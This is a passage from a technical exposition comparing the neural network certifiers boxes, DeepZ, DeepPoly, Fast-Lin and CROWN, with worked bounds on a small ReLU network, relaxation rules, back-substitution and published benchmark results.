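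DeepZ does not apply this requirement to ReLUs, which allows a steeper and thinner strip but also includes negative outputs. With the requirement, the lower line would have to start at (l, 0) and stay below the flat part of the graph, so its slope would be 0 and the strip would be the same rectangle that boxes use.

### Where boxes do better on the small network

The small network starts with x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 − e2, both in [−2, 2]. The ReLU rule gives

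x5 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3

x6 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4

and each of these ranges over [−1, 2]. Adding and subtracting them gives

x7 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

x8 = e2 + 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4.

The e2 terms cancel in x7, so its upper bound is 3. This proves that x7 never exceeds 3, which boxes could not prove. However, its lower bound is −1, although x7 is the sum of two ReLU outputs and cannot be negative. The ReLU applied to x7 was active in the box analysis and now counts as unstable. With l = −1 and u = 3, the rule has s = 0.75 and m = 0.375:

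x9 = 0.75·x7 + 0.375 + 0.375·e5 = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.375·(e3 + e4 + e5).

| Quantity | True range | Boxes | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| Margin, x9 + 1 | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [0.25, 4] |

The margin is at least 0.25, so DeepZ proves the property. Unlike boxes, DeepZ would get the same bound by subtracting the formula for x12 from the formula for x11, because both contain the formula for x10 and the shared terms cancel. DeepZ's result lies between the two AI2 can get on this network, which are [1, 3] with one join and [−3, 5] with the other.

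Still, boxes give the better lower bound, 1, which is the true minimum. The lower line y = s·x is negative wherever x is negative, so the zonotope contains negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce. If the bias in x11 were 0.5 instead of 1, boxes would prove that the margin is at least 0.5, but DeepZ's lower bound would be −0.25 and its proof would fail. DeepZ's zonotopes, like AI2's, can therefore give looser bounds than boxes, even though they are a richer domain.

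One remedy is to run both analyses and keep the tighter bounds at each neuron. Then x7 and x9 lie in [0, 3] and the margin lies in [1, 4]. The certifier also has to use these intervals in the final check, because the formulas can still give looser bounds. Since x7 is now known to be non-negative, its ReLU counts as active and x9 gets the same formula as x7, which still ranges over [−1, 3]. A certifier that computed the margin from this formula alone would get a lower bound of 0, which is worse than before, and could not complete the proof. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) gives a ReLU rule that takes a box as an additional input. Whenever the box excludes part of the zonotope, this rule produces a zonotope strictly inside DeepZ's.

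Another option is to use slope 0 at every unstable ReLU, which gives y = u/2 + (u/2)·e. This hybrid of boxes and zonotopes, called hBox, never allows a negative output, and its affine steps are still exact. But y shares no symbol with x, so the relation between them is lost. On the small network, hBox gives the same bounds as boxes, [0, 4] for x7 and [1, 5] for the margin. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), relaxations can rarely be ranked strictly by tightness, and of those compared there, only hBox is strictly tighter than boxes.

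### Tests on networks with up to 88,500 neurons

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Each pixel could change by up to epsilon in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a broader kind of region than AI2's brightened images. On the MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, where DeepZ did better than AI2, Fast-Lin, a form of linear bound propagation, matched DeepZ's precision but took up to 2.5 times as long.

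For their largest networks, Singh and colleagues report results only with DiffAI training, which includes bounds from abstract interpretation in the training objective.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Epsilon | Images proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
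| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The ConvSuper result shows that DeepZ can analyze a network of this size in a little over two minutes. It is much weaker evidence of how precise DeepZ would be on an ordinary network of the same size, because DiffAI trains a network to make such proofs succeed. One reviewer of the paper made this objection and added that other researchers had already reported verified error rates of around 5% for perturbations of 0.1 or more. The sample is also small, and even if the 100 images are typical, 97 proofs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

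The three rows for ConvBig on MNIST show how new symbols slow the analysis. A larger epsilon makes more ReLUs unstable, each of which adds a symbol, and the average time more than triples between 0.1 and 0.3. The share of images proved robust falls to 37%, but the results don't separate the remaining images that have a misclassified neighbour from those that are robust but that DeepZ can't prove. Another reviewer suggested running attacks on the same images to get an upper limit on robustness, but the published results include no such comparison. On CIFAR-10 the proofs cover very small changes, since 0.006 is about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image.

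DeepZ also worked on networks with smooth activations. It proved 74% of the MNIST properties at epsilon 0.03 on each of two networks, one sigmoid and one tanh, that had 3,010 hidden neurons and were trained on attacked images. On a convolutional architecture with 4,804 hidden neurons, it proved 82% at epsilon 0.1 with sigmoid but only 33% with tanh. The tanh network may be less robust, or its steeper curves may make the strips too loose. Running time on these networks barely changed with epsilon because every smooth neuron adds a symbol, however narrow its input interval.

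## DeepPoly: two linear bounds for every neuron

DeepZ's zonotopes contain negative ReLU outputs because the two lines bounding the ReLU graph must be parallel. DeepPoly instead keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron, and their slopes can differ. Singh and colleagues designed the domain for neural networks as a compromise between boxes, which are fast, and polyhedra, which are precise.

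### The domain

Number the neurons in the order in which the network computes them, and count the input and the output of a ReLU as two neurons, as in the small network. For neuron i, DeepPoly stores

- a linear lower bound L_i, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons with smaller numbers,
- a linear upper bound U_i of the same form,
- two numbers l_i and u_i, the concrete bounds.

The concretization is the set of all vectors x for which L_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ U_i(x) holds at every neuron i. For a network with n neurons, it is therefore defined by exactly 2n linear inequalities, while a general polyhedron can have any number.

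The concrete bounds do not appear in this definition, but they must satisfy the invariant that every vector in the concretization has l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. The linear bounds therefore already imply the concrete bounds, which DeepPoly stores so that later rules can look them up instead of recomputing them.

Unlike zonotope formulas, DeepPoly's linear bounds stay short however many neurons are unstable, because they refer only to earlier neurons, usually those in the previous layer. Most of the computation happens later, when DeepPoly turns a linear bound into a numeric one by substituting the bounds of earlier neurons until only the inputs remain.

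### One lower bound for each ReLU

Let x be the input of a ReLU and y its output. For a stable ReLU, both linear bounds are exact. For an unstable one, DeepPoly keeps the upper side of the triangle relaxation but replaces its two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, with a single lower bound.

Keeping both lower sides would make the number of inequalities grow exponentially. In the small network, x5 would have the lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 would have 0 and x4. Substituting these into x7 = x5 + x6 gives four lower bounds for x7: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. A sum with p positive coefficients would get up to 2^p lower bounds, and one with n negative coefficients would get up to 2^n upper bounds. Fifty positive weights on unstable neurons could therefore produce about 10^15 inequalities.

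The single lower bound is a line through the origin, y ≥ αx, with slope α between 0 and 1. It is sound because αx ≤ 0 = max(0, x) when x < 0, and αx ≤ x = max(0, x) when x ≥ 0. The upper bound is the same line as in the triangle relaxation, which is already known to lie above the graph. The rule only adds inequalities that bound y, so every vector that satisfied the old inequalities satisfies the new ones too once it is extended with its true ReLU output.

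DeepPoly chooses α to minimize the area between the two lines over [l, u]. Integrating the difference between them gives

area = ½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)).

This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. If u ≤ −l, DeepPoly uses α = 0, which gives an area of ½u(u − l). Otherwise it uses α = 1, which gives an area of −½l(u − l). The lower bound is therefore y = 0 when most of the input interval is negative and y = x when most of it is positive.

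For l = −1 and u = 3, DeepPoly's shape has an area of 2, compared with 3 for DeepZ's parallelogram and 1.5 for the triangle. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's and equals it when u = −l, as at x5 and x6 in the small network.

The concrete upper bound of y is u and the concrete lower bound is α·l. With α = 1 the lower bound is l, which is negative even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The invariant requires this bound because the two lines allow any y from l to 0 at x = l. The concretization therefore contains vectors with negative y, which a concrete lower bound of 0 would exclude. With that bound, the analysis would treat a second ReLU applied to y as active and pass y through unchanged, which is wrong for those vectors. The real network never produces them, but an abstract transformer has to be correct for every vector in the concretization.

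*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* avoids this by including the concrete bounds in the concretization, so a vector must satisfy all four inequalities at each neuron. A certifier may then store 0 even when α is 1.

### Smooth activations and max pooling

For an S-shaped function f such as sigmoid or tanh, DeepPoly chooses between two slopes. One is (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l), the slope of the chord joining the curve's points at l and u. The other is min(f′(l), f′(u)), the slope that DeepZ uses.

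The lower line passes through the left end of the curve, (l, f(l)). If l > 0, the curve flattens towards the right and stays above its chord, so the lower line is the chord. Otherwise, the lower line has DeepZ's slope. The upper line passes through the right end, (u, f(u)). If u ≤ 0, the curve steepens towards the right and stays below its chord, so the upper line is the chord. Otherwise, the upper line has DeepZ's slope. The concrete bounds are f(l) and f(u).

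When the input interval has 0 in its interior, both of DeepPoly's lines have DeepZ's slope, and its shape is the same as DeepZ's strip. The two shapes differ only when the interval lies to one side of 0. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], DeepPoly's lower line is the chord, with slope 0.111, and its upper line has slope 0.045. The lines are 0.131 apart at x = 1 and meet at x = 3. DeepZ's strip is 0.131 tall along its whole length, so it has twice the area of DeepPoly's shape.

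For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether the concrete lower bound of one neuron in the block exceeds the concrete upper bounds of all the others. If so, that neuron is always the largest, and DeepPoly sets the output equal to it. Otherwise, the linear lower bound is the neuron with the largest concrete lower bound, and the upper bound is a constant, the largest of the concrete upper bounds. For two neurons a in [0, 3] and b in [1, 2], the output y satisfies b ≤ y ≤ 3, so only the lower bound depends on the network's input. DeepPoly's rule needs much less computation than AI2's, which splits the shape into one case per neuron in the block.

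### Back-substitution

For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are the affine expression itself, so the step is exact. The next ReLU still needs concrete bounds. DeepPoly could insert the concrete bounds of the previous layer into the expression, but that is the box rule and has the same weakness. It uses back-substitution instead. To find l_i:

1. Start with the expression L_i.
2. Replace each neuron x_j in the expression with one of its linear bounds. If the coefficient of x_j is positive, use L_j, and if it is negative, use U_j.
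3. Multiply out and add up the coefficients of each remaining neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a number remains.

The procedure ends because the highest neuron index in the expression falls with every round. The linear bounds of an input neuron are constants, so the last round turns the expression into a constant. The same procedure finds u_i if it starts with U_i and swaps the two bounds in step 2.

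The sign rule makes the result sound. If w ≥ 0, then x_j ≥ L_j implies w·x_j ≥ w·L_j. If w < 0, multiplying x_j ≤ U_j by w reverses the inequality and gives w·x_j ≥ w·U_j. Each replacement therefore never raises the value of the expression, so the final number is at most x_i.

The last round has a closed form if the inputs lie within distance epsilon of an image x0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives it for several ways of measuring distance. For an expression A·x + b over the inputs, the minimum is

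A·x0 + b − epsilon·‖A‖.

When epsilon limits the change in each pixel separately, ‖A‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. When it limits the Euclidean distance, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the small network, for example, x3 = x1 + x2 ranges over [−2, 2] on the input square, but only over about [−1.41, 1.41] on the disc of radius 1.

### The small network in full

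The inputs have the linear bounds −1 and 1. The affine neurons x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2 have the concrete bounds −2 and 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. Here u equals −l, and DeepPoly takes α = 0:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1

0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

For x7 = x5 + x6, the lower bound is 0. Back-substitution for the upper bound gives

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, as the e2 terms did in DeepZ. Boxes give 4.

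For x8 = x5 − x6, the two signs need different bounds. The upper bound uses the upper bound of x5 and the lower bound of x6:

x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

The lower bound uses the lower bound of x5 and the upper bound of x6:

x8 ≥ −0.5·x4 − 1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 ≥ −2.

Since x7 is never negative, its ReLU is active and x9 = x7. The ReLU on x8 is unstable, so 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1, with concrete bounds 0 and 2.

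The first output is x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, and its lower bound is 1. Its upper bound takes five rounds:

x11 ≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2

= 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2

≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4

= x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The second line shows why DeepPoly adds up a neuron's coefficients before replacing the neuron with its bound. The neuron x6 enters with coefficient 1 through x7 and −0.5 through x8, which leaves 0.5. A certifier that reused the input-level bounds for x7 and x8 would miss this partial cancellation, because it would use the upper bound of x6 in the x7 term and the lower bound in the x8 term. It would get x11 ≤ 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5, which is at most 6.

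The second output, x12 = x10, lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the concrete bounds of the outputs gives [−1, 5.5] for the margin, which includes negative values, so the proof fails. DeepPoly therefore adds a thirteenth neuron, x13 = x11 − x12, and treats it like any other affine neuron. The x10 terms cancel as before, leaving x9 + 1. Back-substitution gives a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of x1 + 3, which is at most 4. The margin lies in [1, 4], so the network assigns the first class to every input in the region.

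| Quantity | True range | Boxes | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x10, x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5.5] |
| Margin | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] |

DeepPoly matches the lower bounds of boxes and the upper bounds of DeepZ. This result depends on how it breaks the tie at x5 and x6, where α = 0 and α = 1 give the same area. With α = 1, the bounds x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4 give x7 ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. The ReLU on x7 then becomes unstable with u = 3, DeepPoly takes α = 1 again, and the margin's lower bound is 2·x1 + 1 ≥ −1, so the proof fails. Minimizing area is only a local heuristic for choosing the slope, because it ignores how later layers use the neuron.

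### What back-substitution costs

Let L be the number of layers and n_max the number of neurons in the largest layer. Each round of substitution replaces up to n_max neurons with expressions of up to n_max terms each, and there are up to L rounds. Computing the concrete bounds of one affine neuron therefore takes O(n_max²·L) time. For six layers of 500 neurons, this is about 1.5 million multiplications per neuron and 4.5 billion for all 3,000 neurons, up to a constant factor. Running the same network on one MNIST image takes fewer than 2 million multiplications.

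Every other rule takes little computation by comparison. The ReLU rule takes constant time per neuron because it uses the stored concrete bounds. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel.

A user can trade precision for speed by stopping back-substitution after a few layers and inserting the concrete bounds found there. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* tests this on 32 networks with Neuton, a system that turns short specifications of certifiers into programs. For some networks, the number of proofs kept rising until substitution reached the input, while others gained nothing from any substitution. The training method did not predict which networks would benefit. Where the gain ended early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times faster without losing any proofs.

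The same tests include ReuseCert, a variant that saves the expressions from earlier back-substitutions and reuses them in later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but it proved an average of 53% of the properties, compared with 74% for DeepPoly and 23% for boxes. A certifier loses precision in the same way on the small network when it reuses the bounds on x7 and x8.

### Tests on perturbed images

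Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the same kind of region as DeepZ, again with the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, but left out those that the network misclassified to begin with. (They also proved a result about rotated images, which needs an extra splitting step.)

On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved more properties than DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2, and it was the fastest of the four when each ran in a single thread. The other tests compare only DeepPoly and DeepZ. These are the results that the paper states for fully connected networks:

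| Network | Hidden neurons | Epsilon | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

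Both certifiers analysed the same images, so gaps of 20 points or more are too large to be due to chance. On the two smaller MNIST ReLU networks, DeepPoly also left fewer neurons unstable. Tighter bounds in one layer make more ReLUs stable in the next, and a stable ReLU adds no approximation error, so DeepPoly's advantage can grow with depth.

The CIFAR-10 rows are a fair comparison of the two certifiers but provide almost no evidence about robustness, because an epsilon of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step in a stored image.

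The gap on the tanh network is surprisingly large for two rules that often coincide. If every tanh input's interval had 0 in its interior, the two certifiers would compute the same bounds in exact arithmetic. DeepPoly's advantage must therefore start at neurons whose intervals lie on one side of 0 and grow from there. The DeepZ results are also much lower than those in the DeepZ paper, which reported 74% at epsilon 0.03 for one sigmoid and one tanh network of the same size, also trained on attacked images. The DeepPoly paper does not discuss the difference. The networks may not be the same, but the 1% is weak evidence of how DeepZ performs on tanh networks in general.

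On large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the differences are much smaller:

| Network | Epsilon | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
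| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

At epsilon 0.3 on ConvBig, DeepPoly verifies about six more images than DeepZ but takes five times as long. A user with a fixed time limit might reasonably prefer DeepZ on such a network.

DeepPoly ran up to seven times faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, but slower on convolutional ones. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to sparsity. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and DeepZ's representation made better use of this.

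The 2026 paper that introduced Scepter, a faster system for running such certifiers, gives a small example of how back-substitution changes these sparse expressions. Singh and colleagues use two filters of three weights each, with a ReLU layer between them. The expression for an output starts with three terms and ends with five, because the windows of neighbouring neurons overlap. Every position in the layer starts with the same three weights, but after substitution each coefficient also contains the lower slope of a particular ReLU, so the program has to store each position's coefficients separately.

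Whether DeepPoly or DeepZ is faster depends heavily on the program that runs them. In the tests in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, ERAN, an older library, reproduces the 2019 pattern. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly took 13 seconds and DeepZ took 28, but on ConvBig DeepPoly took 158 seconds and DeepZ took 76. With Neuton, the pattern was reversed on some networks. DeepPoly took 17 seconds and DeepZ took 10.5 on a network with six layers of 500 neurons, but on ConvSuper DeepPoly took 71 seconds and DeepZ took 115.

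DeepPoly can still be too slow for work that needs very many proofs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment with 750,000 queries in which DeepPoly was about 8 times slower than DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than boxes. The paper leaves DeepPoly out of its main comparison for that reason. Network size alone is less of an obstacle than it was, since Scepter can complete a DeepPoly analysis of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons.

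### Is DeepPoly always more precise?

Singh and colleagues write that their results indicate DeepPoly is "always more precise" than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on their benchmarks, but their figures for DeepZ contradict this. On ConvBig at epsilon 0.2, DeepZ proved 79% of the properties and DeepPoly 78%, and the two tied at 97% on two other tests. On a smaller MNIST network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more properties for every epsilon up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ was also slightly ahead at 0.008 and behind at 0.012.

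A difference of one image is no evidence that DeepZ is better on ConvBig. However, no general result rules out DeepZ doing better in some cases, because neither certifier's ReLU shape contains the other's. DeepZ's lower line has slope u/(u − l), strictly between 0 and 1, so it is looser than DeepPoly's flat line for negative inputs but tighter for positive ones.

A network with one input x in [−2, 2] is enough to make DeepPoly fail where DeepZ succeeds. Let its hidden neurons be

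h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, x + 2),

and let the margin be h1 − 0.5·h2 + 1.5. The second ReLU is active, so the margin equals h1 − 0.5·x + 0.5, and its true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0. DeepZ has h1 = 0.5·x + 0.5 + 0.5·e. The x terms cancel, the margin is 1 + 0.5·e, and DeepZ finds the exact minimum. DeepPoly has h1 ≥ 0, which leaves −0.5·x + 0.5, and this falls to −0.5 at x = 2. With α = 1 the result is also −0.5, at x = −2. A lower slope of 0.5 would have given the exact minimum, but the area rule never selects it.

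All the exceptions in the 2019 tests come from networks trained with DiffAI, which computes its training bounds with zonotopes. A network trained to keep zonotope bounds tight may well suit DeepZ better than an ordinary network does. This would explain why DeepPoly's large advantage on ordinary networks nearly disappears with DiffAI-trained ones, but the tests did not include the same network trained with DeepPoly's own bounds for comparison.

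A certifier can avoid choosing between DeepPoly and zonotopes by running both analyses and keeping the tighter concrete bounds at each affine neuron. PolyZono, another of the certifiers tested with Neuton, does this. On all 32 networks, it proved the same share of properties as DeepPoly and took longer. For ConvBig at epsilon 0.2, the test used only ten images, too few to reveal a difference of one percentage point. But it used 100 images for a small MNIST network trained with DiffAI at epsilon 0.1, the setting in which DeepZ had been slightly ahead in 2019, and adding zonotopes still produced no extra proofs.

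## The same computation as linear bound propagation

DeepZ and DeepPoly came out of program analysis. Other researchers reached the same bounds from optimization, using different names and notation. One of their methods is Fast-Lin, which matched DeepZ's precision on an MNIST network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* to estimate an image's minimum adversarial distortion, the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

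They also proved that this distance is hard even to approximate. When distance is measured as the sum of all pixel changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n for a network with n neurons, unless P = NP. Fast-Lin therefore computes a distance that is certainly safe, but it doesn't guarantee how close that distance is to the true minimum.

### Fast-Lin and the search for a safe distance

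For a given epsilon, Fast-Lin computes a lower bound on each margin over all inputs within epsilon of the image. If every bound is positive it tries a larger epsilon, and otherwise a smaller one, until the search has narrowed down the largest value it can certify. At an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, it uses the two lines

s·x ≤ y ≤ s·(x − l), with s = u/(u − l).

These are the edges of DeepZ's strip. In the small network, let the input region be all points within epsilon of (0, 0) in each coordinate. Then x3 and x4 lie between −2·epsilon and 2·epsilon, the slope s is 0.5, and

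x7 ≥ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 = x1 ≥ −epsilon

x7 ≤ x1 + 2·epsilon ≤ 3·epsilon.

The next ReLU has slope 0.75, so the margin x9 + 1 is at least 0.75·x1 + 1, which is at least 1 − 0.75·epsilon. For epsilon = 1, this gives x7 in [−1, 3] and a margin of at least 0.25, the same values as DeepZ. The search would settle at epsilon = 4/3, where the lower bound on the margin reaches zero. The certificate is correct but very conservative, because x9 cannot be negative and so the network keeps the same class at any distance.

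Fast-Lin and DeepZ compute the same bounds for every ReLU network when the region is a box. DeepZ's formula y = s·x + m + m·e, with m = −s·l/2, gives the lower line for e = −1 and the upper line for e = 1. To find the lowest margin, DeepZ sets each noise symbol to the end of its interval that lowers the margin. For e, that end is −1 if raising y raises the margin, and 1 if raising y lowers it. Fast-Lin chooses between its two lines by the same rule. Since both lines have the same slope, a neuron's total coefficient in the margin doesn't depend on the choice of lines in later layers, so both methods use the same coefficients. The same argument, applied layer by layer, shows that they also agree on every l and u.

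The two methods can differ for other input regions. Fast-Lin can minimize a linear function over a Euclidean ball directly, whereas a zonotope has flat faces, so it would have to be larger than the ball to enclose it.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues could compare the distances certified by Fast-Lin with exact distances from Reluplex. For two MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average distance of 0.0309 against an exact 0.0777 on one, and 0.0229 against 0.0682 on the other. These are only a third to two fifths of the exact distances, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster.

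### CROWN's backward pass in matrices

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but does not require the lower line to be parallel to it. The lower line can be αx for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN chooses α = 0 or α = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lines, as DeepPoly does.

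The computation is easiest to write for whole layers. Let layer k compute z_k = W_k·y_(k−1) + b_k and then apply the activation function to get y_k, with y_0 as the input. For a network with m affine layers, the margin is a·y_(m−1) + d, where the row vector a is the correct class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's, and d is the difference of their biases. To bound this expression from below, CROWN goes through the hidden layers from k = m − 1 down to 1:

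1. For each neuron, take the lower line of its activation if its coefficient in a is positive, and the upper line if it is negative.
2. Add each coefficient times the intercept of its line to d, then multiply the coefficient by the line's slope.
3. Add a·b_k to d and replace a with a·W_k.

After the last round, the expression is a·x + d, a linear function of the input. Its minimum over the region has the closed form given for DeepPoly. If D_k is the diagonal matrix of chosen slopes, one round replaces the coefficients a with a·D_k·W_k. For an upper bound, CROWN swaps the two lines in step 1.

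For the lower bound on x8 = x5 − x6, the row starts as (1, −1) and d as 0. The coefficient of x5 is positive, so it multiplies DeepPoly's lower line for x5, which has slope 0 and intercept 0. The coefficient of x6 is negative, so it multiplies the upper line for x6, which has slope 0.5 and intercept 1. The row becomes (0, −0.5) and d becomes −1. Multiplying the row by the first weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (−0.5, 0.5). The bound is −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, the same expression that back-substitution produced, and its minimum is −2.

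DeepPoly treats the input and output of a ReLU as two neurons, so one of CROWN's rounds covers two of DeepPoly's. Otherwise the objects correspond one to one:

| Role in the computation | Name in DeepPoly | Name in CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers l and u for a ReLU's input | Concrete bounds | Pre-activation bounds |
| Lines enclosing the activation | Linear lower and upper bounds | Bounding functions h_L and h_U |
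| Replacing neurons layer by layer | Back-substitution | Backward propagation with the matrices Ω (lower bound) and Λ (upper bound) |
| Turning the final expression into a number | Inserting the bounds of the inputs | Closed-form minimum over the ball |
| Subtracting the rival's score first | Additional affine neuron | Difference of two rows of the last weight matrix |

The two methods also have the same time complexity. Zhang and colleagues give O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. DeepPoly takes O(n²m) time per neuron and bounds mn neurons, which gives the same total.

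In Fast-Lin, both lines have the same slope, so D_k doesn't depend on the signs in a. The upper and lower bounds can therefore share one row of coefficients, with different constants. CROWN needs two rows. On an MNIST network with four layers and a CIFAR-10 network with seven, each with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, but its certified distances were 19% to 26% larger. (Zhang and colleagues state that the increase in time was below a factor of 2, but two of their three MNIST timings exceed that.)

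Given the equivalences, this gain and DeepPoly's lead over DeepZ on ordinary ReLU networks both measure the benefit of not requiring the upper and lower bounding lines to be parallel. Neither pair has a method that is always tighter. On the one-input network where DeepZ finds the exact minimum of 0.5 and DeepPoly finds only a lower bound of −0.5, Fast-Lin would also give a tighter bound than CROWN.

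### When CROWN and DeepPoly give the same numbers

The two methods return the same bounds if they use the same lines at every activation, the same l and u at every hidden neuron, and exact arithmetic, because each round then multiplies the same coefficients by the same slopes and weights. If both methods find l and u by a full backward pass at every layer, using the same lines is enough to make l and u the same. The first layer's bounds are exact in both methods, so the first activations get the same lines, the second layer gets the same bounds, and so on.

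As published, CROWN and DeepPoly break the first condition for ReLUs only when u = −l. CROWN sets α to 1 when u ≥ −l, whereas DeepPoly sets it to 0 when u ≤ −l. A tie is unlikely with trained weights, but it happens at x3 and x4 in the small network. There, CROWN's published rule sets α to 1, which lowers the margin's bound to −1 and makes the proof fail. If CROWN instead sets α to 0 when u = −l, it returns the same values as DeepPoly.

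The tie is no reason to prefer DeepPoly's rule. If x3 and x4 each had a bias of 0.01, both methods would choose α = 1 and fail, with a lower bound of −0.98. With a bias of −0.01, both would choose α = 0 and succeed.

Smooth activations are a larger exception. For an interval with 0 in its interior, DeepPoly gives both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to the curve on the right, while its lower line starts at the right end and is tangent on the left. CROWN finds the points of tangency by binary search. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], CROWN's lines have slope 0.204 and are only 0.055 apart, compared with 0.34 for DeepPoly. But CROWN's lines allow outputs from 0.065 to 0.935, while DeepPoly's stay within the true range of 0.12 to 0.88. So the published methods can return quite different bounds on sigmoid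 and tanh networks. The backward pass accepts any valid pair of lines, so either method could use the other's. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version with quadratic bounds on the activation, which DeepPoly's domain cannot represent.

Several papers establish parts of the correspondence. Zhang and colleagues derive Fast-Lin as the special case of CROWN with α = u/(u − l). In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) group DeepZ with Fast-Lin as methods that use parallel lines, and DeepPoly with CROWN as methods without that restriction. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe such algorithms as independent discoveries and take CROWN and DeepPoly as representatives. Methods in the same group can still compute different bounds, which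 is why the three conditions matter.

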